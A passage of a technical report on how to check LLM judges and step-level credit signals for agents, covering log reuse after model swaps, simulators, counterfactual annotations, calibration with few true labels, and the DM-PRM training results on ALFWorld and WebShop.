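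Sometimes the logged action differs from what the agent wrote. Liu and colleagues describe an ALFWorld episode in which an agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1" when it was already at that garbage can. The command wasn't permitted there, so the data-collection program replaced it with "go to cabinet 1", one of the permitted commands that shared the most words with it. The agent went to the cabinet and had to come back. A judge that read only the agent's text would score "go to garbagecan 1", which was never executed.

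The probability of going to the cabinet is the total probability of all the strings that the program converts into that command, and nobody can list them all. Liu and colleagues' baselines instead used the probability of the logged command's text alone.

### Replacing the model partway through an episode

Gonuguntla measured how quickly a log becomes irrelevant when a different model takes over. The study concerns routers, programs that send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Researchers often test routers by looking up each model's recorded answers. This is reasonable for separate questions, but an agent's action changes what it sees next, so the rest of the recorded episode may no longer apply.

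The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. It had four stages:

1. Let one model work on a task to the end, with a limit of 50 steps.
2. Choose points 30% and 70% of the way through, and restore each in a fresh copy of the software by running the earlier commands again.
3. Let the other model continue from there with the original message history (the swap).
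4. Let the original model also continue from the same point (the control), to show how much changes without a swap.

After restoration, 11,701 of 11,702 repeated commands gave the same return code as before. The study covered 30 tasks under each of six conditions, with about 900 runs in total.

The table shows how much of the original episode changed after each fork. "Commands changed" is the edit distance between the old and new command sequences, divided by the length of the longer one. "Log still valid" is the share of the original episode's commands after the fork that came before the first difference.

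| Change of model | Fork | Commands changed: control | Commands changed: swap | Log still valid: control | Log still valid: swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 67% | 94% | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 49% | 75% | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 23% | 90% | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 16% | 61% | 86% | 39% |

After an early upgrade to the larger model, only about 3% of the log was still valid. In about three-quarters of the early swaps, the new model's first command differed from the logged one.

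The controls show that something besides the swap also changed the runs. Even at temperature 0, the small model departed from its own earlier run in 90% to 96% of controls, and the large model did so in about half. The two models used different number formats to save memory, and Gonuguntla attributes the difference between their rates to how the serving software handles those formats. The clearest evidence for the effect of swapping therefore comes from replacing the large model, where an early swap raised the share of changed commands from 23% to 90%.

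The measure compares exact strings, so it counts two equivalent commands as different. Some changes were probably harmless, such as reading the same file with another command. But an importance-sampling estimate would also treat equivalent commands as different actions, and the next state would differ too if it includes the transcript.

Five outcomes changed after swaps, and none changed in 359 controls. Upgrading from the small model to the large one turned three failures into successes, and downgrading turned two successes into failures. These five changes involved only three tasks.

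Gonuguntla also tested a simple way to predict a swap's outcome from logs, by assuming it would match the outcome of the new model's own complete run on the same task. The predictions were right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. In five cases, either the prediction or the actual outcome was a success, and the method got all five wrong. It missed three successes and predicted two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

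The predicted code changes also differed greatly from the real ones, with an average similarity of at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when Gonuguntla used a model's original run to predict its own control, the similarity was only 0.31 for the small model and 0.53 for the large one.

Five cases are too few to estimate how often such predictions fail. The original runs succeeded only 0% to 3% of the time, both models were small and compressed, and the study used one family of models on one benchmark. Stronger agents might reach the same result by different routes, in which case changed commands would matter less. The study didn't test importance sampling or doubly robust estimation. It shows that reusing the rest of a log unchanged is unsafe, and that the corrections would have to be very large.

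The same mistake is easy to make when checking a judge. If the judge prefers a different command at step 12, we can't tell from the logged ending what would have followed that command. A successful log from another agent that used the command isn't enough to tell us either, because that agent may have been in a different situation and continued differently.

### Reducing actions to a few categories

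One response is to evaluate only a few simple choices and ignore the wording. Ozolcer and Bae (2025) did this for a chatbot that analyses data from wearable devices, in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. They described each reply by its tool (none, web search, code or email) and its style (concise or detailed), for eight possible actions in total. The language model that wrote the replies stayed the same.

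Seven students used the coach and rated 280 of its 350 replies. The log didn't include the probabilities of the coach's choices, so Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to estimate them from the conversation and the user's characteristics. They multiplied the ratios for tool and style and capped each resulting weight at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of turns.

A policy that always used a tool had an estimated total reward of 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for one that never did. A narrower definition of reward, based on whether tools worked and on engagement, reversed the order, with estimates of 0.229 for always using a tool and 0.328 for never using one. Always using tools also looked harmful for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their abilities, but there were only seven users across four groups, so that result may reflect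 only one or two people.

Ozolcer and Bae estimate the reward of single turns and state that they don't claim an unbiased value for long conversations. This is a much easier problem, but it leaves out an action's effect on later rewards, which is what matters for credit assignment. In the key-and-door task, taking the key and searching the room both have an immediate reward of 0, so a single-turn estimate would be the same for both.

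Extending the method to whole episodes would bring back the curse of horizon. If the logging policy chose evenly among eight categories at each step and the target policy were deterministic, only about one ten-step logged episode in a billion would match the target policy's choices. We also can't use the categories to evaluate a new model that writes the replies, because two models can both choose a concise reply with a web search and write very different text.

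### Simulating the environment

Another response is to simulate the environment, as ADWM does, which avoids importance weights. ADWM learns from 256 to 744 logged episodes per setting, then simulates new ones in five steps:

1. Take an opening observation from the log, such as a web page, and encode it as 64 numbers.
2. Convert those numbers into inputs that the agent's language model can read in place of text.
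3. Let the agent write an action, and convert it into a permitted command by the same rules that were used to collect the log.
4. Generate the encoding of the next observation by starting with random noise and removing it over 50 rounds, taking the episode so far and the new command into account.
5. Predict the reward and whether the episode has ended. If it hasn't, return to step 2.

ADWM repeats this 32 or 64 times per policy and averages the results. Generating each observation as a whole avoids the errors that build up when a model writes it token by token, but errors can still build up from one step to the next.

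In step 4, ADWM also gives more weight to observations that would make the agent's later actions likely. In tests on WebShop, removing this guidance lowered the rank correlation with true return from 0.90 to 0.30. But the guidance can distort the simulation, because a real website's response to a click doesn't depend on what the agent will do afterwards. Suppose two pages are equally likely to follow a click, and the agent then takes one last action. Both the old and new agents would be certain to take the same action on the first page, but each would pick at random between two actions on the second. Full-strength guidance would raise the first page's probability from a half to two-thirds.

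Even with a perfect model, full-strength guidance does not always reproduce the new agent's episodes exactly. Liu and colleagues state that it does, but their proof drops the behaviour policy's probabilities at a point where they don't cancel.

Although ADWM's average rank correlation was 0.82, its estimates of the actual returns were very poor. These are the figures for one of the ALFWorld agents:

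| Share of random actions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| ADWM estimate | 0.792 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.767 | 0.778 |

The agent that acted entirely at random never succeeded, but its estimate was 0.778. Over the 25 policies with published figures, ADWM's average error was 0.48. Estimating zero for every policy would have given an average error of 0.08.

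The scoring procedure may explain part of this. The main text describes summing predicted rewards, but the appendix algorithm uses a bank of successes and takes the highest value of a quantity labelled as a cosine. This looks like a measure of similarity to successful episodes. Such a score could rank policies correctly without being on the same scale as their returns.

The rankings were also unstable. For the agent in the table, five repetitions with different random seeds gave correlations of −0.50, 0.90, 1.00, −0.30 and 0.80. The published 0.80 comes from averaging the estimates before ranking them.

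The baselines were also weak. Without the agent's full action probabilities, fitted Q evaluation treated the agent as always taking the action with the highest estimated Q. Its standard form had a correlation of about 0.9 in every setting, but only because the formula automatically lowers the estimate as the share of random actions rises. When Liu and colleagues removed this effect, the average correlation fell to 0.10.

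### Who checks the simulator?

Checking the judge against a simulator requires checking the simulator too. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text simulators, treats them both as tools for evaluating agents and as systems that need evaluation. Testing how well a simulator predicts held-out data may not be enough. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between prediction losses and the accuracy of return estimates across several versions of their model.

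Simulator errors can distort credit estimates. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of text simulators, cites cases in which a simulator wrongly reported a rule violation and blocked an action that the real environment would have accepted. Such an error would make a good action appear worthless. The opposite error could make an inaccurate judge look accurate. If a simulator let the agent open the door in state C 60% of the time, the judge's score of 0.6 would seem perfect, although the true success rate is 10%. This risk is higher when the judge and the simulator come from the same language model, because both may overrate trying a door.

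A more direct check is to run the same agent in both worlds. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) compares an agent's success rate in the real environment with its rate in the simulator, then takes the commands from the simulated episodes and runs them in the real environment. If the agent often succeeds in the simulator but the same commands rarely work in reality, the simulator is probably too generous. (The comparison isn't exact, because a fixed list of commands can't adapt when the real environment responds differently.)

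Robotics researchers have shown that a simulator can pass this kind of test. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight robot policies from the same 300 starting states in a standard physics simulator and in a learned video model. The learned model ranked all eight correctly, and its estimates of their success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. Another learned model had a rank correlation of 0.90 but underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points.

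Passing a check with one set of policies doesn't guarantee accuracy for another. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. An agent trained to score well with a judge could easily do either.

A simulator is still worth building if a limited number of real runs can validate it for many later tests, but the log alone can't replace those runs. The runs should include the kinds of decisions the judge needs to be tested on, because a simulator can be accurate on average over whole episodes and still be wrong about single steps.

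### When a judge disagrees with the log

If a judge's score differs from an off-policy estimate on long text episodes, the estimate may be wrong. Suppose an agent's true success rate and the judge's score are both 0.6. In a log of 50-step episodes, a single episode may have nearly all the weight, so a self-normalised estimate would be close to 0 or 1. The correct judge would then appear to be wrong by about 0.6 or 0.4. Agreement is also weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because a simulator and a judge may both overestimate success.

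Before concluding that the judge is wrong, a tester should try the estimator on a case with a known answer. If two agents have already worked on the same tasks, the tester can estimate the second agent's return from the first agent's log and compare it with the second agent's actual average. If this estimate is off by 0.3, a gap of 0.2 between the estimator and the judge is little evidence against the judge. The two agents need to differ about as much as the policies in the real test, because an estimator that is accurate after a small change of prompt may fail after a change of model. A large effective sample size can't replace this check, because reweighting can fail even then, as an experiment in the next section shows.

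The log is much more reliable for evaluating the policy that produced it, because no reweighting is needed. In the key-and-door task, the average return after taking the key is 0.45 in the behaviour policy's log, and a judge meant to predict that policy's results should match this figure. The target policy's average, 0.666, is harder to obtain from the log. For a long text task, the safest way to measure the target policy's return is to run that policy.

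## Correcting a judge with a small number of true outcomes

Running the target policy for every question takes much more compute than asking a judge. Several methods therefore use the judge for most cases, collect true outcomes for a small sample, and use that sample to estimate how far off the judgements are. This works even if the judge is badly wrong, as long as its errors in the sample are like its errors elsewhere.

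### Judgements that fill gaps in a log

A counterfactual annotation is somebody's estimate of what would have followed an action the agent didn't take. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, add such annotations to importance sampling. They had hospitals in mind, where trying a new policy on patients could be unsafe, but a doctor may be able to say what another treatment would have done.

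Adding each annotation to the log as an extra episode doesn't work, even if every annotation is correct. Suppose half of all patients recover under any treatment, for a return of 1, and the other half recover under none, for a return of 0. Every policy then has a value of 0.5. If the log contains one patient of each kind and a doctor annotates the untried treatment only for the patient who recovered, two of the three entries show a recovery, and the estimate for a new policy can be 2/3.

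Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing one unit of weight between each logged action and its annotated alternatives. If every alternative has an annotation and all actions share the weight equally, the estimate works backwards from the end of the episode:

v̂ₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ)(rₜ + γv̂ₜ₊₁) + Σ π(a|sₜ) g(sₜ, a)

The sum covers the actions that the agent didn't take, g is the annotation, and π is the target policy. The behaviour policy's probabilities no longer appear. The estimate is correct on average if each annotation equals the target policy's Q-value on average.

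For example, suppose the agent in the key-and-door task takes the key, waits and fails. With perfect annotations, the estimate for state B is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the estimate for state A is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.5922

This is close to the true 0.6084, although the episode's return was zero. The variance per episode is 0.022, compared with 1.338 for ordinary importance sampling and 0.177 for running the target policy. But annotations this good would make the log almost unnecessary. With the judge's scores as the annotations instead, the estimate averages 0.77 no matter how many episodes the log contains.

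Tang and Wiens tested the method on a simulator of sepsis patients, using 50 logs of 1,000 episodes each. The simulator supplied the annotations, so the results show what good annotations could achieve but not whether doctors or language models can produce them.

| Annotations | Typical error | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| Perfect, added as extra episodes | 0.128 | 0.09 |
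| Perfect, sharing the weight | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Values for the behaviour policy | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| Values for the behaviour policy, after a correction | 0.028 | 0.98 |

The last two rows cover a likely mistake, in which the annotator predicts what would happen if the old policy continued after the untried action. Tang and Wiens correct this by building a rough model of the task from the log and using that model to estimate the difference between the two policies' values.

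The equal-weight version also needs an annotation for every untried action at every step, which is feasible when the actions are a few treatments but not when they are free text.

### Where wrong annotations do least harm

An annotator's errors pass into the estimate, as the judge's 0.77 shows. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that imperfect annotations can be worse than none. It also examined where to use them in a doubly robust estimator, which corrects a value model with weighted outcomes. Annotations can be used to fit the model, added to the outcomes that correct it, or both.

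The safest choice is to use the annotations only to fit the model. Real outcomes then correct any errors the annotations introduce, as they did earlier for the key-and-door judge's inflated scores, so the estimate is right on average even if the annotations are biased. If annotations also replace real outcomes in the correction step, their errors stay in the estimate.

The guarantee still depends on known action probabilities and full coverage, but gaps in coverage are the main reason for collecting annotations. If the behaviour policy always opened the door in B, importance sampling without annotations would give an estimate that is 0.0162 too low on average. With the judge's scores in the value model, the doubly robust estimate would average 0.6327, which is 0.0243 too high. The annotations make the estimate worse in this case because no logged outcome corrects the judge's score of 0.5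 for waiting in B.

In simulations, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues found that systematic bias in the annotations harmed the estimates much more than random noise did. They also tested the methods on data from hospital patients who received intravenous potassium. The logged data came from patients without kidney disease, the target policy was the treatment of patients with kidney disease, and OpenAI's o1 model supplied the annotations. With 100 annotations, fitting only the value model had the lowest error, and Tang and Wiens's estimator had the highest. More annotations helped up to a point and then made no difference. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues studied only single decisions and left sequences of decisions to future work.

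### Language models as annotators

*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at language models as a source of annotations. It used MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from a US hospital, and selected 1,622 patients who had received potassium and 1,187 who had received concentrated salt solution. A language model read a patient's recent test results, medicines and diagnoses, then predicted what the potassium or sodium level would have been three hours after a different dose.

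A fixed formula turns the predicted level into a reward. The reward is 1 inside the normal range, and at a distance d outside it the reward is

exp(−½ (d / 2.5)²)

The normal range is 3.5 to 4.5 for potassium and 135 to 145 for sodium, both in milliequivalents per litre. A potassium level of 6, which falls in the highest of the four categories used to grade the predictions, still earns a reward of 0.84, so moderate mistakes by the model on potassium barely affect the reward. A sodium level of 130, by contrast, earns only 0.14.

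Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues split the patients into two groups so that they would have a true value to check estimates against. One group served as the log, and the other group's treatment served as the target policy. The true value was the target group's average observed reward. They fitted a simple reward model with and without annotations and compared the errors. The F1 scores below measure how well five models predicted the category of a patient's level after the dose the patient actually received.

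| Log → target group | F1, potassium | F1, sodium | Effect of annotations on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women → men | 0.81–0.87 | 0.74–0.78 | Small, since the error was already near zero |
| Without → with a related disease | 0.79–0.88 | 0.75–0.80 | Usually a reduction |
| Low dose → high dose | 0.79–0.89 | 0.77–0.81 | Cuts of up to 83% (potassium) and 49% (sodium) |

The models predicted about equally well in every split, so the benefit depended mainly on how different the two policies were. Annotations helped most when the log contained few examples of the doses that the target policy gave. The F1 scores are harder to interpret because the middle potassium category runs from 3.2 to 5, so a program that always predicted a normal level might also score well.

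The gains levelled off at about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. By then, all the doses were almost equally common in the combined data, and Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues suggest using this balance, measured as entropy, to decide when to stop adding annotations. Entropy doesn't measure whether the annotations are correct, however, and inaccurate ones would raise it just as quickly. Combining the annotations of two models did no better than using the best one alone.

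### Calibrating a cheap judge

The hospital studies add judgements to an existing log. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) instead run each new policy, score all its responses with a cheap judge, and collect expensive labels for a small share of them.

The main test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to anonymous models. Five policies answered each prompt: the base policy, Llama 3.3 70B; a copy of it with a different random seed; the same model with different instructions; the larger Llama 3.1 405B; and a policy that deliberately wrote confusing and unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the "true" label, a quality score from 0 to 1.

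Landesberg and Narayan first calibrate the judge on labelled responses from the base policy. They use isotonic regression, which fits the labels as closely as possible with a function that never decreases as the judge's score rises. Wherever the average label falls as the score rises, the method replaces the neighbouring values with their average.

We can calibrate the key-and-door judge in the same way, using the average return that followed each action in the behaviour policy's log:

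| Judge score | Action | Average return in the log | Calibrated score | True Q for the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | wait in C | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | search | 0.09 | 0.093 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | wait in B | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | open in C | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | key | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.666 |
| 0.95 | open in B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The returns for the scores 0.3 and 0.4 are in the wrong order, so both scores become 0.093. This is closer to 0.09 than to 0.1 because searching is twice as common in the log as waiting in C. The scores 0.5 and 0.6 both become 0.15. Calibration removes most of the judge's upward bias and makes the average score equal to the average return.

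A second version of the method also accounts for response length, because judges often prefer longer answers regardless of quality. It combines the judge's score and the length into one index before fitting the rising curve.

These are the results, averaged over many sample sizes and shares of labelled responses:

| Method | Data | Pairs of policies in the right order | Typical error, without the unhelpful policy |
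|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | New responses | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated scores | New responses | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Calibrated scores, with length | New responses | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Doubly robust, with length | New responses and log | 94.1% | 0.026 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | Log | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Importance sampling with smoothed weights | Log | 47.1% | 0.025 |

Calibration made little difference to the ranking, since the raw scores already put 90.9% of pairs in the right order. It helped much more with the size of the estimates, cutting the typical error by about 70%. Methods that used new responses ranked much better than those that only reweighted the log, which put fewer than half of the pairs in the right order.

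The calibrated method ordered 99% of pairs correctly using all 4,961 prompts, with labels for only 5% of the base policy's responses. This cost about $4, compared with $55 for labelling everything. The $4 excludes checks on the other policies, which would reduce the saving from 14-fold to between 9- and 12-fold at the recommended 50 to 200 labels per policy.

### Confidence intervals that miss the truth

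In 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true value. The key-and-door task illustrates why. Suppose we run the target policy for 1,000 episodes and use the judge's score for the last action as its forecast of success. The forecasts average about 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 0.88, but the true success rate is 0.676. The interval reflects only the random variation in the scores, so running more episodes would narrow it around the wrong number.

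The solution is to add the judge's average error on the labelled cases:

estimate = average of f(S) over all cases + average of Y − f(S) over the labelled cases

S is the judge's score, f is the calibration curve and Y is the true label. For each labelled case, the correction uses a curve fitted without that case, because a curve fitted to the same labels would understate the errors. The result is a doubly robust estimate that weights every labelled case equally.

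The curve is uncertain too, since it comes from few labels. Intervals that ignored this uncertainty contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan therefore resample the prompts 2,000 times, refit the curve each time, and compute intervals from the spread of the results. These intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy, for which the calibration fails.

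A judge saves more labels the better it predicts individual outcomes. If we know the outcomes of 100 of the 1,000 key-and-door episodes, correcting the judge's raw forecasts gives a standard error of 0.041. Averaging outcomes alone would take about 130 episodes to reach the same precision. Even if the judge gave the exact chance of success after each action, 100 outcomes would only be as informative as about 137 without a judge, because most of the uncertainty is in whether the door opens. A judge can save far more labels when the label depends mainly on the text, as a quality grade does.

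### Testing the calibration on each new policy

A curve that is right for one policy can be wrong for another. A judge that gives confident writing higher scores, for instance, will overrate a policy that writes more confidently. Landesberg and Narayan test for this by labelling a few responses from each new policy and checking whether the average residual, Y − f(S), is zero. If it isn't, they recalibrate with labels from that policy or decline to report the policy's value.

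The copy, the larger model and the policy with different instructions all passed. The unhelpful policy had an average residual of −0.31, so the calibrated judge overrated it by nearly a third of the scale. The policy was bad enough that it still ranked last. The failure was smaller in a separate test on programming problems, where GPT-4o mini judged its own code and the average residual was −0.065.

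The test would also work in the key-and-door task. The calibrated score for taking the key is 0.45, which is right for the behaviour policy. The target policy uses the key better, so its true Q for that action is 0.666. The average residual at the target policy's first step is therefore about +0.19, which 100 episodes would be enough to detect.

Passing the test is weaker evidence when the sample is small. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 100 labels can't reliably detect an average shift smaller than about 0.05, and two good policies may differ by no more than that.

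Calibration can also fail when the success rate changes. Suppose a judge says "yes" to 80% of successes and 30% of failures. If 30% of episodes succeed, a "yes" means a 53% chance of success, but if half succeed, it means 73%. Landesberg and Narayan saw this in a test on pairs of chatbot answers, where the first answer won about 51% of the time. Calibrating on a sample where it won 30% of the time made the estimates 0.14 too low, and a sample where it won 70% of the time made them 0.14 too high.

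An older correction, which uses the judge's error rates, avoids this problem. If the judge marks a share p of episodes "yes", the success rate in the example is (p − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3). This correction's average bias stayed below 0.007 under every change Landesberg and Narayan made to the sample. But it was less precise when the calibration sample matched the test, with a typical error of 0.032 against 0.009 for calibration. For agents, the success rate normally changes, as in the key-and-door task, where it is 0.3 for the behaviour policy and 0.676 for the target policy.

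### Why smoothing the weights did not help

Importance sampling failed in the main test even when its effective sample size was high. For the policy with different instructions, the raw weights had an effective sample size of 0.6% of the log. Landesberg and Narayan raised this to 95% by smoothing the weights so that they depended only on the judge's score, but the rankings were still no better than chance.

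Smoothing makes weights more equal, but it adds no information about the target policy. If we gave every episode in the key-and-door log a weight of 1, the effective sample size would be 100% and the estimate would be 0.27, the behaviour policy's value. The smoothed weights here were probably nearly equal too, which would put every policy's estimate close to the base policy's value. That would explain why the typical error was small while the order was random, as long as the four ordinary policies were about equally good.

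Landesberg and Narayan also derive a limit on the precision of any such method. Choose a set of responses that are typical of the target policy. Then

standard error ≥ σ × α / √(βn) × √(1 + χ²)

where α is the share of the target policy's responses in the set, β is the share of the n logged responses in it, σ is the smallest spread of outcomes there, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses within the set. With α = 0.9, reducing β from 0.9 to 0.01 makes the limit about nine times as large. Landesberg and Narayan recommend against reweighting a log when β is below 0.7. Only the copy of the base policy passed, at 0.80.

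They attribute the failure mainly to low coverage and unreliable token probabilities. The evidence for unreliable probabilities is strong, because the copy's effective sample size before smoothing was 26% when it should have been close to 100%. Low coverage by itself explains less. The larger model had a β of 0.19 and a reported 24-fold loss of precision, while the policy with different instructions had a much better β of 0.49 but a worse loss, 61-fold. For these two policies, α / √β is only 2.1 and 1.3, so most of the loss must come from differences within the set of typical responses.

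### A true label from another model

GPT-5's label is also a judgement, so the main test shows only that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's scores. If both models overrate long answers, calibration will preserve that error and the residual test won't detect it. GPT-5 also scored each response only once, at a temperature that makes its scores vary.

The programming test is better evidence in this respect because unit tests determined whether the code worked. With labels for at least 10% of the answers, calibration reduced the error by 32% to 84% for the policies that passed the residual test. For an agent, the corresponding label would be the task's own reward at the end of the episode.

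### When the labelled cases are unusual

All these corrections assume that the labelled cases resemble the rest. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, deal with human raters who differ from the intended users or skip some items. The researchers have a language model imitate raters with particular characteristics, use its ratings to help predict human ratings, and correct the predictions with the available human ratings. The correction gives more weight to a human rating when the sample underrepresents that kind of rater or text.

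They compared this with two versions of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that correct a model's predictions with a random sample of labels. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the true average.

| Method | Artificial data | PRISM (helpfulness) | DICES (harmfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

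The doubly robust intervals succeeded partly because they were wider, but the estimates were also closer to the truth. Learning the weights directly worked better than calculating them as a ratio of two estimated probabilities, especially for text. GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings in the PRISM test, while the DICES ratings came from people.

The method can handle missing labels if the reason they are missing is visible in the data, such as the topic or the rater's age, but not if the outcome itself affects which labels are missing. Suppose users of an agent report every failure but only half of the successes. Opening the door in B succeeds 80% of the time, but only 67% of the reports would be of successes. Calibrating on those reports would change the judge's estimate from too high to too low.

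### From whole responses to single steps

Except for Tang and Wiens's sepsis test, these studies evaluate single decisions or whole responses. Correcting the average return over whole episodes doesn't correct the credit within them. In the key-and-door task, the judge's scores imply a return of 0.85 for the target policy. Subtracting 0.2416 from both of its scores in A would correct this to 0.6084, but the difference between its scores for taking the key and searching would still be 0.5, and it would still score "open" above "wait" in C.

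Calibrating the score of every step, as in the table above, corrects more of the errors, but a rising curve cannot reverse the order of two scores, so "open" in C still scores above "wait". The curve also has to give equal scores the same calibrated value. Waiting in B and opening in C both have a calibrated score of 0.15, although waiting in B is worth 0.2 and opening in C only 0.1. The target policy takes these two actions equally often, so their residuals of +0.05 and −0.05 cancel, and the average residual at the second step is almost zero.

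A per-step version would therefore need more than the judge's score. It could also use the step's position and the task's usual success rate, and it could test residuals separately for different kinds of step. In the example, knowing whether the agent holds the key would be enough to distinguish the two actions.

It would also need true outcomes for individual steps. A program can often check easily whether an agent succeeded, but measuring a step's value requires replaying the episode from that point, unlike with a chatbot, where the hard part is grading the response. Calibration doesn't require a precise value for any single step. If episodes are easy to restore, one rollout from each of 1,000 steps is better than ten from each of 100, because it covers more situations and the randomness of individual rollouts averages out. The confidence intervals should come from resampling whole tasks,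 since steps from the same episode tend to share errors.

Credit depends on differences between actions, so the most useful data would be pairs of actions from the same restored state. A tester could run the policy once after each action and compare the difference in outcomes with the difference in the judge's scores. With 200 pairs, the estimate of the judge's average error on these differences would have a standard error of roughly 0.05. This would take 400 rollouts, about as many as estimating the difference for a single pair with the same precision.

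Errors in different states could cancel out even in this average. If the three states of the key-and-door task were equally common, the judge's scores would predict an average difference of 0.42 between the better-scored action and the other one, close to the true average of 0.39. The judge would look almost perfectly calibrated, even though it underestimates the differences in A and B and predicts a difference in C where there is none.

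Landesberg and Narayan list stepwise doubly robust estimation for agents as future work. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that models that critique agents' work share the biases its method corrects in judges of search results. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests judges on tool-using episodes with labels that are correct by construction, so any fault a judge reports in a clean episode is a false alarm. The labels show whether an episode contains a fault, but not how much the fault reduces the return.

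*EarlyEval* (2026) is closer to a calibrated score for each step. It learns from the final outcomes of past episodes to predict whether an unfinished one will succeed. It updates the prediction after every step so that an evaluator can stop once the result is clear. It uses small decision-tree models because a language model would cost too much to run at each step. It also uses the same predictors for every agent on a benchmark, including agents that weren't in the training data. For a new agent, the prediction after a step reflects how earlier agents fared from similar positions, which may differ from that agent's own chance of success. A change in the prediction also mixes the quality of the action with luck in what the environment did next. Running the new agent several times from a sample of the same positions would show how large these errors are.

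## Training gains as evidence for a credit signal

The most common argument for a credit signal is that an agent trained with it solves more tasks than an agent trained without it. This comparison uses no reference value. It is good evidence that the signal is useful in that set-up, but much weaker evidence that the scores agree with return, because training can improve for reasons that have little to do with how well the scores rank an agent's steps.

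### One question per step

The yes/no judge of Fan and colleagues, introduced at the start of the report, shows how large the gains can be. They published the method in December 2026 and call it DM-PRM, for decision-model process reward model. The judge is Jev 1.13, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. After each episode, it receives the task and the log, and answers the progress question once per step. Fan and colleagues don't train it on labelled steps. They turn each answer into a credit,

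c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where p is the probability of "yes", and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p over all steps of the task's eight runs. The trainer multiplies c by a weight w and adds it to the advantage from GRPO.

Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 150 iterations. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|
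| ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | 66.3 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7 | 92.9 |
| WebShop, standard goals | 59.1 | 72.2 |
| WebShop, goals never used in training | 69.2 | 77.0 |

The ALFWorld figures average three runs per method. The last row uses only one run per method, but it is a cleaner test because most of the standard WebShop test goals also appear in training. Extra computation doesn't explain the ALFWorld gain. Scoring cost less than $20 per run, and training took less time than with GRPO alone because the agents finished their tasks sooner.

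### A reward with no future

The added term treats each score as a reward with a discount factor of zero, so a step gets credit only for its own score. This avoids the loop in which an agent drops a key to pick it up again, because the drop gets only its own low score. But it also means that a step's later effects count only if the judge's score reflects them. The term would push training in the right direction if the scores were the true Q for the agent's current policy, but a preparatory step may get too little credit if the scores only describe whether a step looks like progress.

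The term is not potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy the agent learns, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. In the key-and-door task, a judge that scored searching above taking the key would push the agent towards searching at every update. The outcome would push it towards taking the key, and the policy it learned would depend on w.

The judge also has access to the outcome, because the log ends with a line on whether the episode succeeded. In the first 25 iterations of one ALFWorld run, the kind of step explained 39% of the variance in the scores and the outcome only 7%, so the scores do more than repeat the outcome. The outcome may matter more on WebShop, where Fan and colleagues instruct the judge to treat the purchased product as the right one if the episode succeeded. In one pair of attempts at the same WebShop task, opening the product and buying it scored above 0.9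 when the episode succeeded and below 0.1 when it failed. Some of the credit may therefore be the episode's own reward, moved to the steps that decided it. That could help training, but it doesn't show that the judge could identify those steps without access to the outcome.

### Browsing above buying

Before training, Fan and colleagues average the scores for each kind of action in the first iteration. On ALFWorld, every kind that completes a task scored above the overall mean. WebShop was different:

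| Action | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Go back to the search page | 0.47 |
| Search | 0.46 |
| Open a product | 0.25 |
| Select an option | 0.18 |
| Buy | 0.08 |
| All steps | 0.20 |

These scores are a sensible description of what happened. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, which isn't progress, and most searches are a reasonable start. But an agent can't succeed on WebShop without buying something, and in a pilot run with these scores, the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 in three iterations.

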